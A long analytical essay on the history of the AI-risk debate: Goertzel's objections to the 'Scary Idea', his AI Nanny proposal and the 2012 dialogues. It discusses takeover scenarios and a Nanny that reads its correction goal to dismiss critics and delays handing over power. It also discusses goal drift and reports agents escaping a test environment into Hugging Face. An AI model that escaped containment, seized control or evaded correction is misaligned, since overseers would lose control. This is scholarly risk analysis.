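Goertzel thought human value was probably fairly robust, because it has changed throughout history and already takes many forms. A commenter whom another reader called Shocwave replied that those changes took generations, while an AGI might make its changes in weeks. Shocwave compared human values to a mountain, which can withstand any weather but not a fall into the sun. Another reader said Goertzel had misstated the premise. In this reader's view, the main difficulty was getting human values into a machine in the first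 place, and most AGI programmers underestimated it.

That reader's interpretation of "fragile" was better. Suppose an AI learns to value people's health, comfort and company, but not their wish to decide things for themselves. It might lock everyone in pleasant rooms, even though it has learned most of what matters. We can learn little about such an AI from the history of human values, because the people whose values changed still had the rest of human nature. Goertzel had argued in 2002 that a value centered on humans would be unnatural for a very different kind of mind and unlikely to last. In 2010, he did not explain why he now expected such values to be robust.

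On the third premise, Goertzel said a hard takeoff was possible, but he could not estimate the odds with much confidence. He thought it very unlikely before an AGI had clearly shown the general intelligence of a very bright human, and like Hall, he expected gradual progress toward that level. Shocwave replied that the path to nuclear fission was also gradual but the reaction was not, and that understanding the bomb would not have protected anyone in Hiroshima.

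Goertzel's doubts were mostly about what would happen before AGI reached the critical level, whereas the premise is about what happens afterward. In another LessWrong exchange, a commenter who was almost certainly Goertzel conceded most of the premise. He strongly suspected that a hard takeoff was "extremely likely" once an AGI matched a smart human computer scientist, unless its makers had given it goals that worked against one, but he said he had no compelling argument for this. So he and the institute were closer on takeoff than the blog post suggests.

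On the fourth premise, Goertzel had no strong sense of how a takeoff would turn out if the AGI seemed friendly but nobody had proved it. He expected experiments with early AGIs to show what the outcome depended on. His uncertainty is a reason to doubt the institute's confidence, but not to think the danger is small.

He also accepted something like the fourth premise for other people's projects. He saw a real risk that "nasty people" would take early AGIs and hastily build a superhuman one that did bad things "of its own volition". A LessWrong reader asked how this differed from the Scary Idea. Another compared the difference to that between fearing that someone will misuse nuclear weapons and fearing that any nuclear reaction will set the atmosphere on fire. Policing can help with the first danger but not the second. The comparison fits misuse, but an AGI that goes wrong by itself because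 its makers hurried is much more like the burning atmosphere. Goertzel assumed that a careful team could avoid this without a proof.

### Multiplying the premises

For the Scary Idea to come true, several things have to go wrong. Let *t* be the chance of a hard takeoff, *m* the chance that the AI's values then miss human values badly, and *k* the chance that such an AI leaves no humans alive. The third premise is about *t*, the first two are about *m*, and the fourth combines *m* and *k*. Then:

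chance of extinction by this route = *t* × *m* × *k*

Each number has to assume that the earlier steps have already happened. The figures below are invented.

| Opinion of the premises | *t* | *m* | *k* | Extinction by this route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly certain of every step | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 81% |
| Thinks every step likely | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 34% |
| Thinks every step a coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13% |

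The person in the second row finds every step likely but should still reject the Scary Idea, because 34%, though alarming, is not "highly likely". The calculation also leaves out other ways extinction could happen. If this person sees a 20% chance of extinction without a hard takeoff, that adds 0.3 × 0.2, or six percentage points, for a total of about 40%.

Goertzel complained that people kept showing him that the disaster was possible when he wanted a reason to think it likely. Describing a sequence of events that nothing rules out is enough to show that it is possible, but showing that it is likely requires justifying a high probability for every step, including the failure of people's precautions.

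On LessWrong, pjeby tried to meet the demand with a short summary. He argued that an AI as capable as a good human programmer would improve itself whenever this served its goals, until it was far smarter than anyone. Its intelligence would bring it power, and it could kill people without hating them, just as people step on ants without hating them. He also argued that we should expect its values to be wrong, because humans care about many separate things and no general principle generates the whole list. The summary clearly explains how things could go wrong and supports a fairly high *t*, but it provides much less evidence about how often developers who knew of the problem would fail to solve it.

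Commenters in the thread compared two estimates that measured different things. One cited a poll at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks that put the risk of extinction from machine intelligence at 5%, and thought this made a 2005 estimate of Yudkowsky's look overconfident. Another pointed out that the 5% was the chance both that someone would create AI and that it would turn out unfriendly. Yudkowsky's figure assumed that AI already existed and that Novamente had finished first. If the people in the poll gave AI only a 10% chance of arriving, their 5% would imply a 50% chance of extinction once it arrived.

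### What a proof could cover

Even someone who accepts the danger may doubt the remedy. Goertzel was "quite unconvinced" that provably safe AGI was feasible, for several reasons:

- A proof depends on assumptions, and someone has to judge them reasonable. He wondered whether that would be most scientists or the institute itself.
- Proofs about computation describe idealized computers. Real ones obey physical laws, and scientists' understanding of those laws keeps changing.
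- No proof can exclude every surprise. His example was a race of aliens who are waiting for humanity to reach an IQ of 333 before they swoop down and eat everyone.
- A proof that a system will achieve a goal G is of little use unless someone can turn "safety" into a precise G. People know their values largely through practice and empathy, which are hard to formalize.
- An AGI that runs on realistic hardware would probably have to be somewhat unpredictable. GOLEM might be provably safe, but it needed far too much computing power.

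The points about physics and aliens apply to a stronger proof than the one Yudkowsky wanted, as he had told Goertzel in March. A LessWrong commenter made the same correction, explaining that the AI would prove to itself that a change to its code preserved its values. The commenter compared Yudkowsky to a programmer who figures out how a badly written program works before fixing it, instead of patching whichever line seems to cause the trouble.

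This narrower proof is easier to imagine, but it guarantees less, because it would protect a wrong goal as well as a right one. So Goertzel's objection about G matters most. The closest thing to an answer in the thread was CEV, which he had already called "incredibly infeasible".

Shocwave thought that anyone who believed a proof impossible should stop working on AGI. Another commenter disagreed, and distinguished plans that would certainly turn out well if they succeeded, but had almost no chance of succeeding, from plans that might succeed and might or might not turn out well. This commenter was baffled that the second kind got so little attention. Someone replied that the target was so small that without a proof the chance of a good outcome was about zero.

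That reply gets closer to the real disagreement than most of the thread. If testing, human feedback and gradual development can raise the chance of a good outcome from 1% to 50%, it makes sense to use them while looking for something better. If they only raise it from one in a million to two in a million, they are a waste of time. Nobody could test this in 2010 because no advanced AGI existed.

### Build, study, then decide

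Goertzel wanted to find out by building some. In the second half of the post, reprinted by IEET, he proposed a plan with four steps:

1. Build early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, scientists' helpers, video game characters and robot butlers.
2. Study their ethics by experiment, as well as their thinking.
3. Develop a theory of AGI intelligence and ethics from the results.
4. Let humanity decide together what to do next. It might build a superhuman AGI, pause development because of the risks, or create an "AGI Nanny" to watch over the world.

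Some defenders of the Scary Idea thought even the first step could be too dangerous. They did not object to testing separate components, but argued that running a complete self-improving AI might set off a takeoff, even in a test environment. One said that the untested parts of a program nearly always have bugs, and that the untested parts of an AGI would include the "not killing us all" parts. When someone suggested that the machine could fix its own bugs, another defender answered that it would not want to fix a bug in its utility function.

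A critic replied that this "just sounds crazy", arguing that people able to build an intelligent machine should also be able to build a test environment that could contain it. The critic added that another team might finish first while the institute searched for a proof.

Events since then have given each side some support. Much of what researchers know about reward-seeking comes from experiments on working models, such as the tests on versions of o3, and theory alone probably could not have supplied those results. But during an evaluation, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, although the damage was nothing like that of a takeoff.

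The last step of the plan is the weakest, because Goertzel did not explain how humanity would decide anything together. Later in the same post he wrote that humanity "is not going to voluntarily halt technological progress". If he was right, a pause was never a real option, and building early AGIs would make the dangerous ones arrive sooner without giving anyone a way to stop.

As a compromise, one commenter suggested building AGIs but not letting them apply their own improvements until someone had a proof of safety. A few dozen such systems, with IQs between 180 and 220, could help find the proof. The commenter thought such a project would be safer than one that built nothing, provided it stayed about a year ahead of reckless rivals. Another reader worried that the AI might find a security hole and start modifying itself anyway.

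### Whether a small chance is enough

Shocwave's main objection was that the danger does not have to be likely to justify stopping. In this calculation, stopping to work on a theory of Friendliness is worth 0, successful AGI is worth 1, and the end of humanity is worth −1,000,000. If AGI has a 1% chance of ending humanity, continuing is worth:

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000,000 ≈ −9,999

Even if the Scary Idea itself has only a 1% chance of being right, continuing still comes out at about −99.

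Someone compared this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God. A commenter called ata thought the comparison unfair, because 1% is not a ridiculously small probability and things with a 1% chance happen quite often. But ata also objected to treating the other 99% as a single happy outcome, since it would include other possibilities that the calculation should count.

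Another reader warned against treating uncertainty as a reason for alarm. The economist Martin Weitzman had argued that uncertainty about the worst effects of climate change can overwhelm an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Jim Manzi replied that by this reasoning people should spend the most on whatever danger they know least about, and the reader gave killer vacuum cleaners as an example.

Shocwave's calculation has a more practical gap, because it assumes that if Goertzel stops, nothing bad happens. Several commenters pointed out that caution could hand the race to whoever took the least care. Suppose a less careful rival would then build an AGI with a 2% chance of ending humanity. Let *s* be the chance that stopping gives someone time to finish a theory that removes the danger. Then:

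expected loss from stopping = (1 − *s*) × 0.02 × 1,000,000 = (1 − *s*) × 20,000

The expected loss from continuing is about 10,000, so stopping is better only if *s* is above 50%. If extinction were a thousand times worse, both expected losses would be a thousand times larger and the threshold would still be 50%. The size of the disaster therefore doesn't determine whether one project should stop when others will not.

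Goertzel added that delaying AGI would also lead to deaths, because advanced AGI could help cure diseases. He told the people accusing him of risking a Holocaust that they were, in effect, killing his grandmother. A commenter on LessWrong put the world's deaths at 150,000 a day, which is about 55 million a year. A 1% chance of killing the 6.8 billion people then alive is an expected loss of 68 million. On these figures, removing a 1% risk of extinction would justify a delay of about 15 months.

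That is shorter than many people would guess, but the calculation's assumptions favor Goertzel. It assumes that AGI would end all deaths as soon as it arrived, and it leaves out people not yet born. Dropping either assumption would justify a longer wait.

### Hanson, Bostrom and the question of allies

In his post, Goertzel claimed that most other knowledgeable futurists who had come into close contact with the institute's ideas also rejected the Scary Idea. He named the economist Robin Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Ray Kurzweil.

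Hanson had run the blog *Overcoming Bias* with Yudkowsky and debated takeoff with him there. He replied to the post in *Goertzel on Friendly AI* (Hanson, 2010). He doubted that one unnoticed machine in a basement could take over the world within a month. He thought that if one could, its makers would have only a remote chance of constraining it with a provably friendly design, and an even smaller chance if they were a small, secretive team.

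But Hanson also expected the world economy to suddenly start growing much faster, with machines providing most of the intelligence. He thought uncontrolled competition would inevitably produce creatures with different values from ours and behavior we would dislike. In that sense he saw "a fast takeoff to unfriendly AI as likely". He considered this acceptable, if not ideal, because human values have also moved away from those of our ancestors. He thought trying to prevent it through a world government would be riskier.

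Hanson was an awkward ally because he rejected the institute's remedy and its story of a lone machine but thought its fear about values would probably come true. He did not say whether humans would survive alongside those creatures, which is what the Scary Idea is about.

Bostrom's position was less clear. When a LessWrong commenter asked for evidence that Bostrom rejected the Scary Idea, another cited his paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which warns against AI without friendly goals. The first commenter replied that Goertzel also urged caution. The paper did not settle the question at issue, which was whether Bostrom thought projects like OpenCog would probably end humanity unless a theory of Friendliness came first.

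Bostrom later moved closer to the institute's position in public, or at least became more explicit. Goertzel (2015), reviewing Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* under the same title, described it as arguing that advanced AI was potentially a major existential risk. Bostrom wanted heavy regulation, perhaps with development limited to a small set of government-approved researchers. But calling the risk potentially major is not the same as calling extinction highly likely, and the book is weak evidence of what he believed in 2010.

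### The missing estimate

Yudkowsky does not seem to have answered the post directly in 2010, so his readers searched his earlier work for the single clear argument Goertzel had asked for. They found his 44-page chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* and *What I Think, If Not Why*, which, as its title indicates, leaves out the reasons for his views. A commenter called Louie recommended a two-page paper by Kaj Sotala. Sotala explained that it dealt with how an AGI might become more powerful than humanity, so it supported only the third premise.

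Goertzel said in a comment that when he talked with people at the institute, they usually told him the argument was really complex and that he should read LessWrong. When he said he had read it and asked for a systematic version, they told him nobody had had time to write one.

XiXiDu (2010), in *What I would like the SIAI to publish*, made a similar request on 1 November, asking the institute to show how it arrived at its probabilities so that other people could put in their own numbers and check the result. The post quoted Michael Anissimov, who worked for the institute and had told a mailing list in July to "stop taking the numbers so damn seriously". He wanted its readers to consider a range of possibilities and how likely each one seemed to them. Anissimov had a point, since nobody could measure these probabilities, but "highly likely" is itself a claim about probability, and the people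 who made it should have been able to explain roughly how they reached it.

If an AGI as good as a smart computer scientist would probably take off, Goertzel's experiments had to produce a reliable theory of AGI ethics before any project reached that level. He did not say how long he expected the theory or such an AGI to take, though he should have given readers an estimate too.

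## The AI Nanny

Goertzel's 2010 plan left humanity to decide together what to do about advanced AI, although he doubted that people would ever choose to halt technological progress. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) proposed an AI slightly smarter than humans that could force them to halt it. The AI would watch over the whole world and hold off the singularity until people had had time to learn how to bring about a good one, then step aside. He followed this with a journal article in 2012.

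His case for the Nanny had five premises:

1. Nobody can practically halt the advance of technology.
2. As technology advances, people can do more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
3. Humans will become less and less able to monitor technology and head off disasters.
4. A Nanny is significantly easier to build than an AI that would very probably bring about a good singularity.
5. A permanent or very long restriction on new technology would be undesirable.

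To illustrate the second premise, Goertzel asked what a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young scientists could do if they joined forces with terrorists, both then and a couple of decades later. He thought regulators were too slow to keep up. If the US gave up AI, nanotechnology and synthetic biology, he expected China and Russia to see an opportunity and keep developing them. Yudkowsky's Friendly AI might solve the problem, but Goertzel thought it would take "astounding breakthroughs in mathematics and science". He wanted the Nanny to give researchers time for that work.

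### The Nanny's powers and goals

Goertzel described a general class of systems and left the design open. The Nanny would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would have access to powerful online and physical surveillance systems around the world. It would control a huge number of robots and connect to robot factories, self-driving cars and home automation systems. It would choose the actions it calculated would best achieve an explicit set of goals, including seven its programmers would build in.

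| Built-in goal | Closest earlier idea | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid changing the built-in goals | Yudkowsky's stable supergoal | Friendly AI |
| Avoid changing its own intelligence rapidly | Precautions against a hard takeoff | Friendly AI |
| Hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years | Mostly Goertzel's own | Neither |
| Help end disease, involuntary death and scarcity of useful goods | An explicit duty to do good, as in MedEthEx | Machine ethics |
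| Prevent technologies that would threaten its other goals | A first AI that stops rivals from appearing | Friendly AI |
| Avoid actions that a strong majority would oppose if they knew about them in advance | Limits that respect people's choices | Machine ethics |
| Stay open to thoughtful people's suggestions that it is misreading its goals | Deference to people; Yudkowsky's correctable AI | Both |

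Not all of these resemblances show borrowing. Goertzel discusses Yudkowsky's proposals in the article but names no machine ethicist. The duty to end disease and death has the form of a duty in MedEthEx, but its content is closer to Yudkowsky's 2001 summary of Friendliness, which also singled out involuntary death.

Machine ethics could have helped Goertzel, because the seven goals he gave the Nanny can conflict. A laboratory might be developing viruses that destroy tumors, using methods that would also let a terrorist create a plague. The goal of ending disease is a reason to let the laboratory continue, and the goal of preventing dangerous technology is a reason to close it. MedEthEx had learned a principle for deciding which of its three duties should win when they conflicted, but Goertzel gave the Nanny no such principle.

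The rule about majorities also protects people less than it seems. If a strong majority means two-thirds, the Nanny could do something that 60% of humanity would oppose. It could also do terrible things to a small minority if most other people did not mind.

### What might stop a singularity

Goertzel's 2012 article was one of 26 responses to a paper by the philosopher David Chalmers. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers restated the paper's argument that human-level AI will arrive within centuries. He argued that it will lead within decades to AI smarter than humans, and then to AI as far beyond the smartest humans as humans are beyond mice. In his view, all of this will happen unless a "defeater" prevents it. Situational defeaters include catastrophes and resource shortages. Motivational defeaters arise when people or machines could build smarter successors but lose interest or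 decide not to.

In *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), Goertzel took up Chalmers's suggestion that motivational defeaters are the most likely reason a singularity would not occur in the next few centuries. He offered the AI Nanny as one plausible way this could happen. As AI, nanotechnology and synthetic biology became more destructive, people might want protection and build a machine to provide it.

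The Nanny only partly fits Chalmers's category. Its builders have decided against a singularity, at least for now, but everyone else may want one as much as ever, and the Nanny stops them by force.

Chalmers had also distinguished internal constraints on AI, such as giving it the right values, from external ones, such as confining it. In *Introduction*, the guest editor's opening to the journal issue, Awret (2012) presented Goertzel as wanting both. The Nanny would be an external constraint on every other AI, but only internal constraints could keep the Nanny from going wrong, since nothing outside it would be strong enough to hold it back.

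Goertzel supported building a Nanny more strongly in the 2011 article than in the abstract of the 2012 one. In 2011 he concluded that trying to build one was "probably a good idea", though he said he had come to this opinion gradually and reluctantly and that the idea irritated him. He described the article as a "call to brains", not a call to arms. In the 2012 abstract, he says that he will "explore" the idea and that humanity "may" find a Nanny desirable.

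The abstract also mentions a Nanny that prevents a singularity forever, and GreaterWrong's short encyclopedia entry *Nanny AI* lists this as an option. A permanent Nanny makes sense as an answer to Chalmers because it would explain why a singularity never happened, but Goertzel's fifth premise is a reason not to build one.

### Whether a Nanny is easier than Friendly AI

In their 2012 book chapter "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute disputed the fourth premise. According to GreaterWrong's summary, they suggested that programming a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI.

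A machine that controls the world's robots could do enormous harm with a badly specified goal, whether or not it rewrites itself. For instance, a machine told to end involuntary death could persuade everyone to die voluntarily. The makers of such a machine would have to describe what they wanted, get the machine to pursue it, and make sure that it accepted corrections. Yudkowsky and Hibbard had argued about these same problems since 2003.

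Goertzel had already heard a stronger objection, that a Nanny would be harder to build than a self-improving AI that stayed Friendly. He found this "wholly implausible". He argued that keeping an AI's goals intact through radical self-modification raised difficult philosophical and technical problems, and that nobody could remove the uncertainty in creating something massively smarter than themselves. He considered the Nanny, by comparison, "merely" a very difficult and very large engineering project.

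Goertzel was right that the Nanny avoids one major problem by not rewriting itself much. It also needs a less complete account of human values, because it only has to keep the world in decent shape for a while. But the remaining problems are serious enough that his confidence was unwarranted. A commenter on the LessWrong thread *Ben Goertzel interviews Michael Anissimov* similarly thought that a Nanny would probably require less understanding than full Friendly AI, but that Anissimov was right to challenge Goertzel's certainty that he could design one that worked.

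Goertzel's confidence also depended on the kind of AGI he expected. He thought an AGI with explicit goals, such as OpenCog, would be fairly easy to turn into a Nanny. He admitted that this might be harder if the AGI closely imitated the human brain and its designers had a weak understanding of how it represented things. Today's neural networks are not copies of the brain, but their designers have the same difficulty understanding them, so by Goertzel's reasoning they would be harder to turn into a Nanny than he hoped.

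### Staying only slightly superhuman

Goertzel called the Nanny "mildly superhuman", but the gap between humans and apes is not mild for the apes, who can do little when humans decide whether they keep their forests. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019) concluded in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* that a Nanny this intelligent would pose exactly the same control problems as any other strong AI.

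The AI Nanny might not stay at that level either, because its built-in goals discourage only rapid changes to its intelligence. If its ability grew by 2% a year, which few people would call rapid, it would be about 52 times as capable after 200 years.

The Nanny might well seek more resources and power. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had argued in a paper on "basic AI drives" that AI systems would tend to do so. Goertzel called the paper an instant classic but considered its arguments mainly evolutionary. He thought they applied to an AI competing for survival with others of similar strength, and the Nanny would have no such rivals. But even without rivals, the Nanny's own goals would give it reasons to acquire more computers and cameras, which would make it better at curing disease and at catching people who were secretly building AI.

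Others asked why the Nanny would not change its goals and become a dictator. Goertzel answered that people should not assume it would think like a human. He argued that "power corrupts" describes human psychology, and that an AI designed to pursue certain goals has no automatic reason to replace them. This is close to Yudkowsky's Gandhi argument. In 2002 Goertzel had been much less sure that an AI would keep its goals, because he thought the meaning of a goal would shift as the concepts around it changed. The Nanny's limits on self-modification reduce that danger, but it would still learn about a changing world for 200 years, and its concepts could change as it did.

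Goertzel took the problem of misinterpretation more seriously, calling it tough and "without a perfect solution". The seventh goal was his main safeguard, and he acknowledged that the Nanny might misinterpret that one too. The Nanny is supposed to listen to "intelligent, thoughtful humans", so it has to judge who they are, and it could decide that anyone who thinks it has made a mistake doesn't qualify. When Goertzel imagined someone discovering a fatal flaw shortly after the launch, his entire reply was "Oops." He wanted people to gain some experience with the system before giving it too much power.

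### Arriving too late

Chalmers found Goertzel's article very interesting but had a different worry. Even if people could build a Nanny, it would be much harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence. By the time they had a Nanny at one level of intelligence, someone else would probably have an ordinary AI at the next level up, and the Nanny would be obsolete.

The recent pace of progress strengthens this objection. If the time horizons that METR measures kept growing about tenfold a year, and turning the best available system into a Nanny took an extra year, ordinary systems would by then handle tasks about ten times as long as those the Nanny's original system could handle.

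Chalmers considered whether a worldwide project with far more resources than any rival could solve the problem. He doubted that countries could coordinate well enough, and warned that a single rogue group breaking away before the Nanny was finished could make things worse than if nobody had tried. He still thought the idea "deserves serious consideration".

A Nanny might defeat a smarter rival if governments had already put it in charge of the data centers the rival needed. But if governments could agree to do that, they could probably also agree to shut the data centers down themselves, and would then have less need for a Nanny.

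Once in power, the Nanny would have to keep stopping rivals. When someone asked how it would recognize a technology smarter than itself, Goertzel compared the Nanny to a friendly, highly intelligent person supervising a room full of chimps. The comparison leaves out that humans, unlike chimps, would have built their supervisor, and some of them would still know how to build one.

A small failure rate would matter a great deal over 200 years. If ten groups a year tried to build a rival and the Nanny stopped each attempt with 99.9% reliability, its chance of stopping all 2,000 would be:

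0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.135, or about 14%

To have a 90% chance of stopping every attempt, the AI Nanny could miss no more than about one in 19,000. Fewer people might try if they expected it to catch them, but it would still need to be extremely reliable.

### Who would control the Nanny

Goertzel agreed that installing a Nanny would "sort of" require a world government. Either one party would have to impose it on everyone else, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate far more closely than they did in 2011. He thought both were conceivable and that cooperation would become easier once leaders understood the dangers of new technology.

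Imposing a Nanny could start a war. Turchin and colleagues pointed out that if an AI created in the US prevented China from creating one, this might count as an act of war under international law. A country that learned of the plan might launch a nuclear strike to stop it. They thought a world government was unlikely to form peacefully under current conditions. Changing this might take a disaster, such as an AI-based computer virus that devastated infrastructure or a self-improving AI that failed spectacularly.

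Another objection was that the developers might secretly program the Nanny to obey only them. Goertzel replied that if others suspected this, they would probably capture the developers and torture them for the password, which gave the developers a good reason not to do it. This is a poor safeguard, because people might also suspect honest developers, and the Nanny could protect dishonest ones once it was running. His other suggestion, that an open, international and democratic community should develop the Nanny, was better because it would at least let many people look for a hidden override.

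Goertzel defended the scheme by comparing it to government. He found both "odious", but thought that without government, gangs of armed thugs would take over. He argued that Stone Age people had managed without one because they were few and had few dangerous technologies. He thought people now needed a Nanny for the same reasons they had once come to need governments.

But governments depend on many people to carry out their orders. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can resign, and in many countries voters can remove their leaders. The Nanny's robots would give people no such opportunity. Goertzel's comparison therefore supports having an enforcer, but it is a weak argument for one that nobody can disobey.

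### Whether it would ever leave

Goertzel chose the word "nanny" because a nanny watches over children while they grow up and then goes away. He picked 200 years for convenience. When someone objected that people might work out how to build a Friendly superintelligence after 20 years and then have to wait another 180, he replied that they would be alive and having a pretty good time, so they could be patient. His list did not require the wait, since the Nanny was to hand over power *within* 200 years.

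A worse problem is that the list requires the Nanny's successor to be more intelligent, but not to be good. If nobody had solved Friendly AI by the deadline, a Nanny that followed the handover goal literally would give control of the world to an unfriendly superintelligence. And if the Nanny had succeeded in preventing dangerous technology, there might be no smarter AI to take over.

Goertzel suggested that if the hard problems were still unsolved, people could launch the Nanny again for another couple of centuries, perhaps with a more sophisticated condition for giving up control. That would avoid a disastrous handover, but it could also make the Nanny permanent. If the condition requires people to be ready, someone has to judge whether they are. The Nanny can postpone its departure indefinitely if it is the judge, while a group of people eager for the singularity may declare success too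 soon.

A better condition might require that, after years of public testing, both the Nanny and a large majority of people approve a particular successor. Even this would depend on the Nanny's honesty, because people would get their information from a world that it watched and largely ran.

### Weaker Nannies

Turchin and colleagues divided AI safety solutions into local ones, which make one AI safe, and global ones, which ensure that no AI anywhere is dangerous. They sorted the global solutions into four groups: having no advanced AI, having one AI that prevents others, having many AIs that police each other, and making humans part of AI. They placed the Nanny in the second group and expected it to lead to a world they called "Better now", in which civilization continues in almost its present form, with benefits such as cures for diseases.

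They also described four versions of a Nanny:

1. A surveillance system with little intelligence of its own that enforces a ban on self-improving AI.
2. A large neural network, built by an international project, that relies on extensive knowledge more than on flexible reasoning.
3. A network of specialized AIs that act as police.
4. Goertzel's highly intelligent Nanny.

A weaker Nanny is easier for people to control but may be less able to control AI research. Turchin and colleagues hoped to find a "Goldilocks" path between the two dangers. They suggested building the Nanny from opaque neural networks, which it would have trouble improving, and making it too large to escape onto the internet. But neural networks already help with AI research although nobody fully understands them, so opacity does not prevent an AI from helping to build a better one.

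*First human upload as AI Nanny* proposes using an upload, a computer copy of a human mind, as the AI Nanny because Goertzel's version would still be superintelligent and hard to control. An upload would be less alien and might share human values from the start. But Goertzel had answered the fear that the AI Nanny would become a dictator by saying that only humans are corrupted by power, which would not work for a copy of a human.

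Turchin and colleagues listed another of Goertzel's projects, SingularityNET, elsewhere in their classification, among systems in which intelligence spreads through a network without any central agent. In *Goertzel CV May 2021*, Goertzel (2021) gave his main post as chief executive and chief scientist of SingularityNET, which develops distributed AI using a blockchain, a shared record that no single party controls.

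A network like that is hard to reconcile with a Nanny, which needs the power to stop any member from building something dangerous. Goertzel felt the conflict in 2011, when he wrote that he hated bosses, bureaucracies and anything else that restricted his freedom. A decentralized community could still build the Nanny, as he had suggested, but once it was running, all the power would be in one place.

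### Delays enforced by governments

Some recent proposals keep Goertzel's aim of buying time but have governments enforce the limits. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) includes monitoring computing power, banning some research into algorithms, and surveilling AI researchers' computers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that relies mainly on controlling chips and restricting research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how governments could check each other's compliance with such restrictions, since countries will not trust each other to enforce an agreement on themselves.

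These plans have a large advantage over the Nanny, because nobody has to make a superhuman machine safe before the delay can begin. People can also repeal a treaty that turns out to be a mistake.

They do need Goertzel's first premise to be wrong, and the importance of hardware gives some reason to think it is. The strongest AI systems need huge numbers of advanced chips, and in 2019 Turchin and colleagues counted only about 200 chip factories in the world. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests that stopping chip production might be enough to delay dangerous AI by decades if the hardware for it does not exist yet.

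Goertzel's second premise is a bigger problem for them. If better algorithms halved the number of chips needed each year, an AI that required 100,000 chips today would require only about 100 in ten years. This is one reason to restrict research as well as hardware. *Technical Requirements* aims to leave consumer computers unmonitored unless advanced models spread widely or dangerous AI comes to need very little computing power. In either case, governments would have to watch an enormous number of ordinary machines, and might well use AI to do it.

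## The dispute from 2012 to 2026

The Singularity Institute still had no systematic argument for the Scary Idea when it hired Luke Muehlhauser in September 2011. Besides debating Hibbard, Muehlhauser argued in writing with Goertzel, starting in January 2012, and with Pei Wang, starting in April.

Muehlhauser opened both conversations with the same points of agreement: AGI was likely this century, it could destroy humanity or be the best thing that ever happened to people, and a good outcome would take careful effort. Goertzel accepted all of them, and so did Wang, depending on what "AGI" meant. Both disagreed with Muehlhauser about how likely a disaster was and what researchers should do about it.

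### An admission from the institute

Goertzel told Muehlhauser that he had had much the same argument with six people connected with the institute. One was Anna Salamon, who gave a guest lecture in 2010 in a course Goertzel and his father taught at Rutgers University. As Goertzel remembered it, she told the students that a superhuman AGI was almost sure to destroy humanity unless its makers based it on an explicit theory of Friendliness. When he asked why, she gave the argument about random minds. He replied that nobody was planning to build one, and she then said only that the risk was not zero and people should be careful.

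Goertzel asked the institute to give up the Scary Idea, publish a rigorous argument for it, or admit that it was an intuition. Muehlhauser came close to the third option, as he and Goertzel recorded. He said the idea was a common view at the institute but that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it, "at least, not to my satisfaction". He planned to write up whatever he still believed after working through the arguments.

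Goertzel said he would stop his work if someone gave him a rational argument that it would most probably destroy humanity. Taken literally, this threshold is so high that he could continue even with a 40% chance of killing everyone.

He returned to the subject at the end of their second conversation, *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), which they finished in May. In a democracy, he wrote, a rough intuition is often enough to start a project, but stopping someone else's takes an ironclad argument or a lot of hysteria. He was right about most projects, but democracies make exceptions for those that could harm bystanders. Regulators can block a new drug without proving that it kills people, because the company has to provide evidence that it is safe.

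Goertzel also admitted that his intuitions were stronger than his arguments. He felt strongly that a properly raised OpenCog would turn out benevolent, but he could argue only that it might. Both sides had this gap between intuition and argument in 2012, but it is more serious for the side that intends to build the machine.

### Wang's machine that learns its goals

Wang objected to the institute's whole idea of what an AGI would be. In *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser and Wang, 2012), he started from his definition of intelligence as the ability to adapt to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. By this definition, an intelligent system never has enough time or information to work out the best action, so it has to rely on what it has learned. Goertzel had made a related complaint in January, when he pointed out that the standard mathematical arguments for reasoning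 by probability theory do not hold for minds with limited computing power.

In Wang's theory, this limit also applies to goals. The system starts with some goals from its designers and derives others from its beliefs about how to achieve them. Suppose a household robot is designed to please its owner. It learns that a tidy kitchen pleases her, so it forms the goal of tidying the kitchen. It doesn't have time to recheck the connection whenever it acts, so it may eventually tidy the kitchen even when this annoys her. The robot still has its original goal, but the derived goal now has more influence on what it does.

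Wang concluded that designers would have to educate an AGI by controlling its experience, especially its early experience, because choosing its first goals carefully would not make it safe. He compared demanding a safe design to requiring parents to give birth only to a "safe baby" who will never become a criminal. Even education could not guarantee safety, he argued, because a machine with good goals can still do damage in a new situation if it does not know enough. A proof would not help, since what the machine will do in the world is an empirical question.

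He therefore rejected Muehlhauser's proposal to speed up safety research and slow down work on AI's capabilities. He thought nobody could develop a serious theory of how to educate an AGI without understanding how it worked, and he expected researchers to learn most of the theory by interacting with "baby AGIs", as parents learn by raising children.

Muehlhauser asked whether, by the same reasoning, scientists should make bird flu deadlier in order to learn how to protect people from it. Wang answered that nobody had the evidence to ask other researchers to slow down, but he did not discuss the example. Muehlhauser also listed safety problems that people could study without an AGI, such as finding out what humans want.

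Their main disagreement was about which goals change. Muehlhauser agreed that an AGI would keep revising its *instrumental* goals, which it pursues as a means to something else. But he thought an advanced AGI would protect its *final* goals, which it pursues for their own sake, for the reason Yudkowsky had illustrated with Gandhi. That argument works for a machine that checks each change in itself against its final goals. Wang's household robot makes no such check, and its goals change through ordinary learning, without any decision to change them.

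Today's language models fit Wang's theory best during training, when experience shapes whatever goals they have. They fit it less well afterward, because developers usually stop updating a model's weights before releasing it. The text a model processes can still change its behavior, but the next conversation normally starts from the same weights.

### Why changing goals are worse news

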